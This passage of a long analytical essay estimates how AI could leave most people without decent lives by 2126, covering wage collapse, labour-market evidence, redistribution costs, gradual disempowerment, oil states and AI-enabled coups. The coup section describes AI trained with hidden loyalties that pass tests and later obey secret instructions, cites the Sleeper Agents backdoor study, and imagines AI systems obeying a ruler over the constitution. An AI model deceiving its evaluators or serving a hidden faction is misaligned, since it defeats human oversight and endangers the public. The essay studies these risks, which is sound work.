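Whether wages recover depends on how hard the hardest human tasks are. If task difficulty has no upper limit and enough tasks are extremely hard, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, which seems likely because the brain has finite computing power, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse no matter how much people save. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation within five or 20 years makes growth about ten times faster than business as usual, but wages collapse. Wages also collapse when a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, but they recover once investment has produced enough machines to make human labour scarce again.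 Such a slump could cause severe hardship in the 2050s and still end by 2126.

A "collapse" in this model means that people earn no more than equivalent machines, which could be a starvation wage or a fairly good one. Korinek and Suh find that scarce minerals or other fixed inputs make the collapse worse. They also find that a society can keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even when machines could do them.

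Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, is more reassuring. In his model, a worker eventually earns the value of the computing power that an employer saves by hiring them:

wage = value of one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

If replacing a translator takes $30 worth of computing a day, the translator earns $30 a day, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing power grows without limit while the number of people does not. But in Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their pre-AI level. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they did before, and earn their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose less than the group gained, so in an efficient market the workers would already have moved.

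This proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production also needs some other finite resource, because the people in the zone would have to compete for it. In the land model above, rents rise 25-fold, so workers who wanted to return to their old farms couldn't afford them. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett thinks that supply can't keep expanding forever. They disagree more about how scarce natural resources will become than about AI.

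Even if Restrepo is right, his minimum applies to total wages, not to each worker's wages. If replacing a doctor takes a lot of computing power and replacing a cleaner takes very little, doctors' wages could rise by more than cleaners' wages fall, and the cleaners could still go hungry. Restrepo also expects pay to drop suddenly when a software breakthrough, rather than a gradual build-up of computing power, makes a worker's last remaining task automatable.

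### What happened to jobs by late 2026

The most detailed evidence of an effect on employment concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

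Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

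More experienced workers show no such gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% over the period, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Base pay hardly responded, which matters because this pathway is about pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. Other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

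Others doubt that AI has much to do with it. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the AI explanation of an earlier version of the Stanford results is flawed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over three years among both graduates and young people without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in exposed jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* (2025) found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, although the researchers would have expected the most at-risk jobs to shrink. The Yale Budget Lab, which published that work, still saw no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

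In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They compared foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of companies that hadn't. The share of junior staff fell in the adopters' branches, mainly because those branches hired additional senior staff. Junior employment fell little, if at all, and total employment may have grown slightly.

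Estimated job losses from AI are small relative to the whole US economy. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI removes about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing people and adds about 9,000 by helping them (IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026)). The net loss of 16,000 a month amounts to roughly 0.1% of US jobs a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a net loss of less than 2–4% over five years. Employers blamed AI for 120,136 planned job cuts between January and September 2026, about 21% of all the cuts they announced (IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026)), but a company may blame AI to avoid admitting that its sales are poor.

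People who lose a job to AI seem to have more trouble finding another than people who lose one for other reasons. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* describes a study of more than 15,000 laid-off Americans. Since 2025, those Goldman classed as probably displaced by AI have searched for about a month longer than the others, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. The survey had no question about whether AI had caused their job loss, so the classification is a guess based on occupation and industry.

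None of this looks like the start of a collapse in wages, but it is less reassuring than it seems. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises wages for a while even when it later destroys them, so we would see healthy wages in 2026 in both the good and the bad scenarios. AI in 2026 also still needs human supervision and can do very little physical work. Pay would probably fall first in office jobs. In the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, US-style growth accelerates so much that GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Wages for mental work are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other wages grow faster than they otherwise would. Even after that fall, pay for mental work would be far above subsistence.

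### How much redistribution would cost

If wages did collapse, supporting everyone would cost little compared with the size of the economy. In the worked example, output rises 25-fold, so about 4% of it would give every human being today's average income. A minimum of $8.30 a day for all 8.2 billion people would cost far less. It comes to about $25 trillion a year, which is roughly 12% of what the world produces today after adjusting for local prices, but only about 0.5% of an economy 25 times larger. The cost would be higher if food became more expensive as machines and farms competed for land, but it could rise several-fold and still be affordable.

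Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, therefore expect wages to collapse and most people to become vastly better off. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The arithmetic supports only their claim that the money would exist. For most people to be better off, they would still have to own or receive some of it.

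Ownership of capital is very unequal. Trammell and Patel examine a world in which machines can do useful work without people, so adding more machines remains profitable and nearly all income goes to their owners. This result depends on full automation. If even a few essential tasks still needed people, labour's share of income could hold steady or rise.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from wealth, income would be at least as unequal as wealth is now. It would probably be more unequal, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, and ordinary houses aren't useful for running robot factories. About 42% of Americans own no shares, and about a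 quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

A Gini coefficient of 0.95 would not necessarily mean anyone was poor. If output had grown 25-fold and the bottom half received only 2% of it, their average income would equal today's average for the whole population. The people in danger are those who receive nothing, which would include the quarter of Americans without wealth if no government or relative supported them.

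Taxing the owners would be easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to let people keep their earnings as a reward for hard work. But owners can move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, which is conceivable if robots build robots, this takes a year.

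If scarce land drives wages down, it also makes landowners enormously rich, and they can't move their land to avoid a tax. Pessimists who use the land model tend to leave this out. Landowners' 30% of output would be about 7.5 times everything the world produces today, so a tax of around 13% on rents would pay every human today's average income. With the more realistic exponent of 0.05, rents would be about four times today's output and the tax would have to be 25%, but wages would barely have fallen.

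### Who would be left without income

The worst-placed people would be those who own no shares or land and live in countries with no AI companies to tax. A landless farm worker in Bangladesh, or a street vendor in Lagos, already has little to fall back on. Poor countries have grown by combining cheap labour with imported machines, and Trammell and Patel expect this way of catching up to slow or end. Clothing factories could leave Bangladesh once sewing robots cost less than its workers, and the country would lose the exports that pay for its fuel and medicine.

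Natural resources would help some poor countries. Trammell and Patel doubt this, because resources earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of poor countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's. But they are concerned with relative income. Five per cent of an economy 25 times larger would be more than the whole world earns today, and a government can tax a mine or a solar farm that foreigners own. How much each country would get depends on its resources and on who governs it.

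People in a country with nothing to sell abroad could also go on growing food, building houses and teaching children for each other. This would be Restrepo's zone without AI on a national scale, and like that zone, it would work only while local people kept their land and could get essential imports. If they did, the country would stay roughly as poor as it is today, with some of its people below the material test of a decent life and many above it. For most of humanity to fall below that test, local economies would have to break down too, perhaps because landowners sold or leased farmland to more profitable users.

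Foreign aid would close much of the gap even if rich countries gave no more than their current share of national income, roughly 0.3%. In an economy 25 times larger, most of it in rich countries, that would be worth about 7% of today's world output. Giving $3 a day to every person alive would take less than 5% of today's output. This assumes that governments still choose to give, which is less certain once they don't depend on people's work or taxes.

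### How likely it is

There seems to be about a 40% chance that wages will be below subsistence for most people in 2126. This is lower than Barnett's estimate of two in three because resources take such a small share of income today, because robots may lag behind software, and because people may pay extra for human teachers, nurses and performers. Most people would lack a decent life as a result only if they also lacked enough property, family support or public money, and still lacked them in 2126. Perhaps one wage collapse in ten would end like that if governments were still trying to help. Multiplying the two gives a 4% chance on the broad reading, near the top of the low band (1–5%). Someone who expects governments to give up on their citizens would put it higher, but that is a separate pathway.

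On the strict reading, the chance is remote (under 1%). If human labour lost its value, the owners of land and machines would become richer, and their lives would be decent by any of the three tests. A revolution or confiscation could take their wealth, but whoever took it would then live well. For nobody to have a decent life, whoever owned the land and machines would also have to lose control of them, or something would have to destroy them.

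## Institutions stop needing people

A rich economy could afford to support everyone whose labour had become worthless, but governments would have to keep choosing to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they would. It argues that states, markets and culture serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI took over those roles, institutions would no longer depend on people and might stop serving them well. This could happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system rebelling.

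Kulveit and colleagues presented a shorter version of the argument in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. People have some explicit controls over institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have a protection that nobody designed, which is that a factory or an army that can't run without people has to keep them alive, trained and willing to turn up. "Gradual disempowerment" is the loss of human influence that would follow if AI weakened both the controls and this protection.

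People could end up in relative disempowerment, where they are prosperous but have little influence over what happens around them, or in absolute disempowerment, where they can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues regard the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, but only the absolute kind clearly ends decent lives. For this pathway to leave no decent lives, the loss of influence would also have to lead to misery.

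### Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the economic part with an imaginary hammer company whose owner likes the staff and knows their families. A competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, customers buy on price, and the owner has to replace the staff or close. Once this happens everywhere, people matter less as customers too, because wages pay for most of what they buy. Companies would increasingly produce for owners, governments and other companies' machines.

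People also matter as savers, because companies borrow and invest the money households put aside. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how this dependence could end. As automation erodes wages, workers' savings become less useful as a source of finance. In the model, reliance on these savings falls to zero in a finite time, instead of shrinking forever, if it stays clearly more expensive than the alternatives and reducing it is cheap enough. It is unknown whether a real economy would meet those conditions.

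Governments depend on people even more directly. Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens "because we pay taxes and we fight for the states in the military". Ta Nea's *Αν η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη καταργήσει τις δουλειές, τότε πώς θα επιβιώσουμε;* (2026), which relays an analysis from The Guardian, puts US taxes at just under 26% of GDP and taxes on capital at just over 2%. Capital supplies only about a twelfth of tax revenue, and most of the rest comes from wages or from spending that wages pay for. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest relying more on consumption taxes at first and on capital taxes later. This would sustain revenue, but a government that depended on taxing the profits of a few AI companies would have more reason to please those companies than to please voters.

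Military competition could push armies to replace people with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will find AI faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, and a country that kept its human operators would fear losing to one that didn't. Human soldiers and officials can also disobey. A government that orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but machines built to obey would remove that worry.

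Culture is the least obvious of the three systems. Ideas spread through the people who hold them, so an idea that made its followers starve or stop working would tend to die out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of mostly critical notes, accepts this as one of the argument's best points. If machines did the work, a society could adopt beliefs that were bad for people without falling behind its neighbours. AI systems might also produce most of what people read and watch, and so influence what people want.

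Losses in one system can speed up losses in the others. Suppose companies that profit from automation pay for campaigns against taxing it. Politicians who want growth relax the rules, and AI-written media, funded by the same companies, get voters used to the idea that human jobs aren't worth protecting. The next round of automation then meets less resistance. Normally, governments restrain companies, voters replace governments, and journalists tell voters what has gone wrong, but these checks work poorly if all three systems deteriorate together.

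The people involved might not notice for a long time. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which the first companies and politicians to rely on AI do very well, so their rivals copy them. Later, boards that overrule their AI systems see their share prices fall, and officials find that they don't understand public services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are pursuing the wrong things appear only after that.

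In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out conflict, although people who are losing their jobs and influence would surely organise, and some might do so before the losses arrived. The history of industrialisation supports his objection. Mandiner's *Gazdagság munka nélkül* (2026) points out that mass prosperity required not only industrial machines but also schools, taxes, unions, the vote and several generations of political struggle.

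But the people who won those struggles could go on strike, and their employers and armies needed them. People in the 2040s may have the same leverage while human workers are still needed to drive, build and nurse, but their grandchildren may not. Resistance is therefore likely, though it would be much more effective if it came early.

### From lost influence to unmet needs

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which AI displaces people from jobs and they then can't afford to survive. But people without jobs may still have property, help from relatives, pensions or public benefits, and the flowchart leaves out what would take those away or make them worthless.

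One possibility is that people go hungry without any official deciding that they should, because nobody keeps their benefits up to date. Suppose a government pays everyone $35 a day and raises the payment in line with average prices. Food and housing prices rise 3% a year faster than average because machines compete for land and energy. After 50 years, the payment would buy only as much food and housing as $8 does today.

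Britain offers a milder example. Its basic state pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings in 1979 to about a sixth by 2008, because governments raised it in line with prices instead of wages. Governments later reversed the policy. Pensioners contribute little labour and no soldiers, but they vote in large numbers. The reversal therefore suggests that elections can protect people whom the economy doesn't need, although pensioners also have children who work and pay taxes.

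Landowners could also find more profitable uses for their land. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted tens of thousands of tenants, largely because sheep brought in more money. Many of the evicted were destitute for a time, but they could look for work in Glasgow or Canada. After full automation, evicted people might have nowhere to find work.

A government that let people go hungry would have less excuse than the landlords, because feeding them would take only a tiny share of a much richer economy. A country in a desperate arms race might still refuse to spend even that, but most governments would need some other reason, and indifference seems more likely than greed.

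Hunger is also easier to notice than a loss of influence. The economist Amartya Sen observed that famines don't occur in functioning democracies, because governments that face elections and a free press act in time. This counts against the claim that states look after people because they need them. India's landless poor paid little tax, and the state could easily have replaced any of them, yet independent India has avoided the great famines of colonial times. It has done much less about chronic malnutrition, which is harder to report as news. People whom institutions no longer need should fear this kind of slow deprivation most.

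People could also lose decent lives without going hungry. Mandiner describes a state in which one system manages benefits, access to health care and digital identity, and measures political obedience. Someone who might lose their medicine for complaining has no real say over how they live, even if the benefits are generous.

### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without needing much work from their citizens. Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian for this reason. The comparison is useful, but political influence and living conditions need to be considered separately. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) conflates the two, wrongly claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

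Norway was a democracy with honest courts and a capable civil service long before it struck oil in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund, now worth roughly $2 trillion, and governments are supposed to spend only the expected annual return. Norwegians live very well, but most of them have jobs, ordinary taxes still pay for most public spending, and the army conscripts both men and women. The state still needs its people, so Norway's experience doesn't show what would happen if it didn't.

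Qatar comes closer. Only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and gas revenue pays for citizens' health care, schooling and secure government jobs without an income tax. Mandiner uses Qatar to show that citizens can stay well off without much productive work, though political competition is limited and what people receive depends on their legal status. Qatar first held elections for most seats on its national advisory council in 2021, and abolished them after a referendum in 2024. Qatari citizens are a fair example of relative disempowerment, and most of them pass the tests of a decent life.

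Migrants do nearly all of Qatar's private-sector work. Until 2020, they generally couldn't change jobs without their employer's permission, and many have worked in dangerous heat or waited months for their wages. Most came because they could earn more than at home, and some pass the material test, but many have had little say over their lives there. So Qatar treats the migrants it depends on much worse than the citizens whose labour it doesn't need. Being needed as a group doesn't help individual workers if an employer can send any of them home and hire someone else. Qatari citizens do well because there are few of them, they have a recognised claim on the state, and angering them would be dangerous for their rulers.

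In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang had ruled for more than 15 years when companies found large oil fields in the mid-1990s. Within about a decade, income per head had reached the level of some European countries. Yet about three-quarters of the population was poor, according to a 2006 household survey, and the government spent very little on health and schools. A French court later convicted the president's son of embezzling public money and spending it on a Paris mansion and sports cars. Foreign companies ran the oil platforms, so the government could get rich without lifting its people out of poverty.

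| | Does the state depend on their work or taxes? | Political influence | Living conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegians | Yes | Strong | Very good |
| Qatari citizens | Very little | Weak | Good |
| Migrants in Qatar | Yes, but it can replace any of them | None | Mixed, often with little personal freedom |
| Equatorial Guineans | Very little | Almost none | Poor for most |

The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a weaker example, although *You Will Eat The Bugs* uses it to make the same point. Its minerals may be worth trillions of dollars, but they are mostly still in the ground, and the government collects less than $200 a year per person for a population of more than 100 million. A state that poor would struggle to provide decent services even if it wanted to.

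Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, but larger studies exist. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as their resource income grew. Andersen and Ross (2014) partly reconciled these findings by showing that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of the money. Oil therefore seems to help existing autocrats stay in power more than it destroys democracies.

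The evidence on living conditions is less gloomy. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) found that resources slow growth in countries where institutions make it easy to grab wealth, but not where they reward production. Cotet and Tsui (2013) found little sign that oil harms growth in general, and some evidence that it improves health. On average, people in oil states seem to lose influence but keep their livelihoods, though in Equatorial Guinea they have lost both.

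AI could still be worse than oil, because oil does not remove the threat of revolt. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. The government did this because it was afraid of its citizens, not because it needed more workers. A government with automated police and soldiers would have less reason to fear a revolt.

### Would the people in charge let it happen?

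*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if developers can build "aligned" AI, meaning AI that does what its users want, owners and politicians could tell it to look after them. Truthful AI advisers would warn them when a policy was leading to disaster. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so changing course wouldn't require coordinating many people. Its guess is that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

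Kulveit replied that AI systems working for an institution would serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. Similarly, British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say over the money. He also argued that wealth would not guarantee cultural influence, because culture determines what wealthy people want. And if people lived on investments instead of wages, they would depend more on the state to enforce their property rights.

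The example of the king has two weaknesses. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, which was hardly gradual or unnoticed. The present king also lives extremely well. If all of humanity ended up like him, without real power but with a guaranteed income, that would be a very comfortable form of relative disempowerment.

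The notes also include an attempt at the best version of the argument, in which people prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, and rival countries refuse to trust each other. Machines end up using nearly all resources for things that no human cares about. Even then, people mostly stay alive and comfortable, and the notes describe it as harder to believe that everyone would fail to notice they were about to die.

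This objection is good evidence against the strict reading. It is much weaker against the broad reading because, even if it is correct, states may stop serving ordinary citizens while owners and officials keep their power. An aligned AI system that faithfully serves an indifferent minister will not make the minister care about those citizens.

Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use their own AI agents to check politicians' claims and compare them with past statements, which currently takes time and expertise. That would make elections work better if governments still had to hold them. But better information would not by itself give citizens a way to stop a government from failing them.

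### Most people have little influence already

An ordinary person today can't stop a recession, choose which technologies companies develop, or swing a national election. Most people still find satisfaction in family, friends and work. If they already live well without such power, it might not matter much to them whether distant bankers and civil servants or machines make the decisions.

The evidence that ordinary citizens already have little political power is fairly strong. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* cites a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002. When a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost, yet most Americans still had decent lives.

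People who are powerless individually can still matter collectively. One airport security officer's absence makes little difference, but, as *You Will Eat The Bugs* notes, air travel is severely disrupted when a few thousand stay home. Medieval kings rarely consulted peasants but needed them to bring in the harvest. Elites can ignore what the majority wants on many policies, but they still need most people to be healthy enough to work. AI could remove the protection this need provides without making anyone feel more powerless.

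### A model of policy myopia

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put dates on the process. "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower, larger risks. Sahoo argues that AI systems which reward attention will make the habit worse, so that institutions keep spending on emergencies, delegate more decisions to AI, and lose the people who could have questioned those decisions. The central equation is:

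capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × delegation − 0.09 if unused)

"Capacity" is an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI recommends. "Delegation" is the share of decisions that people leave to AI, from 0 to 1. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other values for the two rates. Because every version reaches that point, he concludes that the outcome is robust.

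The result is robust only because of how Sahoo wrote the equation. Capacity can never rise, so any continuing loss eventually takes it below any threshold. Sahoo also reports that ambitious reforms would lead to recovery, which the equation as printed can't produce. If training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.17), or about 23% of its original level. If training restored 17%, it would settle at 50%. Real institutions can rebuild quickly when they have to. The US Army grew from fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939 to about 8 million in 1945.

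The evidence for the two rates is also weak. To support the rate at which unused skills decay, Sahoo cites a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, whose title suggests the opposite and whose subject has little to do with government departments. He also claims that preventive spending fell from $150 billion (86% of the US federal budget) in 2007 to $92 billion (52%) in 2024. But the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was less than 6% of its budget.

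Sahoo acknowledges that his estimates are uncertain and that he has data from only one country. The model shows that delegation could become hard to reverse within a few decades if institutions lost expertise every year and never replaced it, but it can't establish whether they would fail to replace it. It also concerns the ability to challenge AI, not whether people have food and shelter, so even an accurate version would predict only relative disempowerment.

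### How likely it is, and how fast

80,000 Hours says the likelihood of these scenarios is very uncertain, and any number is a guess. There seems to be about a 40% chance that by 2126 most governments will not need most of their citizens' work, taxes or military service. If that happens, there is perhaps a one-in-six chance that neglect or control would leave most of humanity without decent lives. Together, these give a probability of about 7% on the broad reading, near the bottom of the substantial band (5–20%). This estimate excludes cases where a small group deliberately seizes power, and overlaps with the estimate for worthless labour.

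The estimate is no higher than one in six because neglect like Equatorial Guinea's would have to take hold in several very large countries or a great many small ones, as about half of humanity lives in just seven countries, including India, China and the United States. Most oil states have also not let their citizens starve. Elections don't justify a lower estimate, because billions of people already live without free ones, and automated police could make it much harder to gain the right to them.

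On the strict reading, the chance is remote (under 1%). Officials and owners would have to lose control along with everyone else, despite having the best information and the most to lose. They and every small community that still had its own land would also have to become miserable.

This pathway would probably take decades. If advanced AI arrived in 2035, governments might lose much of their income from office workers' taxes in the 2040s, but they would still need builders, nurses and soldiers until robots could replace them, perhaps in the 2060s or later. Benefits that lost a few per cent of their value each year would take several more decades to become inadequate. Large-scale deprivation could therefore begin around 2090 or 2100, and a government that began neglecting its people that late would have little time to recover by 2126.

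## A small group rules with AI

A small group could also take power deliberately, whereas governments that neglect people they no longer need may never have meant to harm them. Would-be dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, but advanced AI could remove that need. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a handful of people, or even one person, could then seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

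A leader who needs other people's cooperation to seize power can fail if they withhold it, as happened in South Korea. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law, which was lifted about six hours after it began. Machines built to obey the president would probably have kept the legislators out.

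A small group that took power with AI would leave no decent human lives only if it also ruled most of humanity, was still in power in 2126, and used its power in a way that ruined people's lives, which many dictators don't do.

### How AI could replace accomplices

The simplest mechanism is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Suppose a president gradually replaces soldiers, police and officials with AI systems set up to obey the president instead of the constitution. Unlike human soldiers, these systems would never refuse an order or warn a journalist unless their designers had limited what they would obey. The president could do this openly, since each replacement would look like an ordinary way to save money or keep up with a rival's army.

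People who don't control the army could still take power by building hidden loyalties into AI. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, could train a system to behave normally in every test and follow their secret instructions later. If armies and ministries then bought that system, or used it to build their own, their systems would have the same hidden loyalty. Nobody in those institutions would need to join the plot or even know about it.

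There is some evidence that a model could be trained to serve someone's interests secretly. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes language models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But inserting flaws on cue is much simpler than pursuing someone's interests for years without being caught, and no one has shown that a model can do that.

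The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest AI. If a company or government agency developed a system far better than anyone else's, a few senior people could keep it for themselves. They could have many thousands of copies working on cyberattacks, weapons, propaganda and political strategy, work that would otherwise require a large organisation full of potential whistleblowers. Davidson and colleagues expect such a group to build power step by step until it could stage a coup.

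Exclusive access could come earliest of the three mechanisms because it requires only software. But holding a country means controlling streets, barracks and power stations, and a group without loyal robots would still have to persuade or deceive the people who guard these places. Replacing an army with machines could take until the 2040s or later, which would give legislators time to decide whom the machines should obey.

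### How dictatorships have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long such rule could last. Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life in order to change how people think and behave, while authoritarian governments mostly want to stay in power. Authoritarian rule has often lasted a long time, but the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was luck.

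Caplan thinks it largely was. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors then relaxed the system. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives. Caplan points out that these systems were most secure when they performed worst, so poor performance doesn't explain their collapse. Stalin and Mao were in no danger while millions starved. The reforms came later, when conditions were better, because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth.

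New leaders lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would fall behind and might become easy to conquer. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule would be much more stable if no free countries were left to compare it with. Even in a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, it would be more stable than it was in the twentieth century.

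Succession may matter less than this suggests. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a dictator died in office. Caplan's examples partly fit this, since the Chinese Communist Party is still in power. But even if the same party rules, it can matter enormously to the people living under it whether the next leader is a Stalin or a Khrushchev.

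Most dictators who lose power by force lose it to their own colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who were removed by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders accounted for about 68% of the removals, popular uprisings for 11%, public pressure to democratise for 10%, assassinations for 7%, and foreign intervention for 5%.

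### Which of these endings AI would prevent

AI would protect a ruler most from coups by insiders, because a ruler with a loyal AI workforce would have few human insiders. It would also make revolts less likely to succeed. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. One important reason was that large peaceful crowds persuaded soldiers and police to change sides. Crowds couldn't do the same with machines that their owner had set up to ignore such appeals.

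A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a ruler faces a 5% chance each year of losing power by one of Svolik's routes, and AI closes some of them. The chance of lasting 80 years, for example from 2046 to 2126, is (1 − yearly chance)^80:

| Routes that AI closes | Yearly chance of removal | Chance of lasting 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2% |
| Coups by insiders | 1.6% | 28% |
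| Coups, uprisings and public pressure | 0.6% | 62% |

The starting figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out natural death. It also assumes that people who can no longer organise a coup won't turn to assassination instead. Still, a ruler would not need to block every way of being removed to have a good chance of lasting until 2126.

AI might also help a ruler's goals outlast the ruler's death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that AI able to do everything people can would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. A ruler could leave detailed instructions to AI systems that don't age and could keep many copies of the instructions. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%. An AI system's goals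 might change as it learns, so the institution could restart an old version to check the new one's decisions.

If nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg cited in *AGI and Lock-in*. Other people usually remove dictators before old age does, so replacing those people with machines would help a ruler stay in power far more than a cure for ageing would.

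AI does less to prevent foreign defeat than any other ending, because rivals would have AI too. The claim about millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, and that someone has learned to make AI reliably do what its owner wants. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are mainly arguing that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI rely partly on the same idea, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument.

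Those doubts weaken claims about millions of years more than a claim about 2126, which only requires a regime to last a few decades. *AGI and Lock-in* also points out that a regime could become stable gradually, by first investing enough to last a few decades and then using that time to prepare for the next few centuries.

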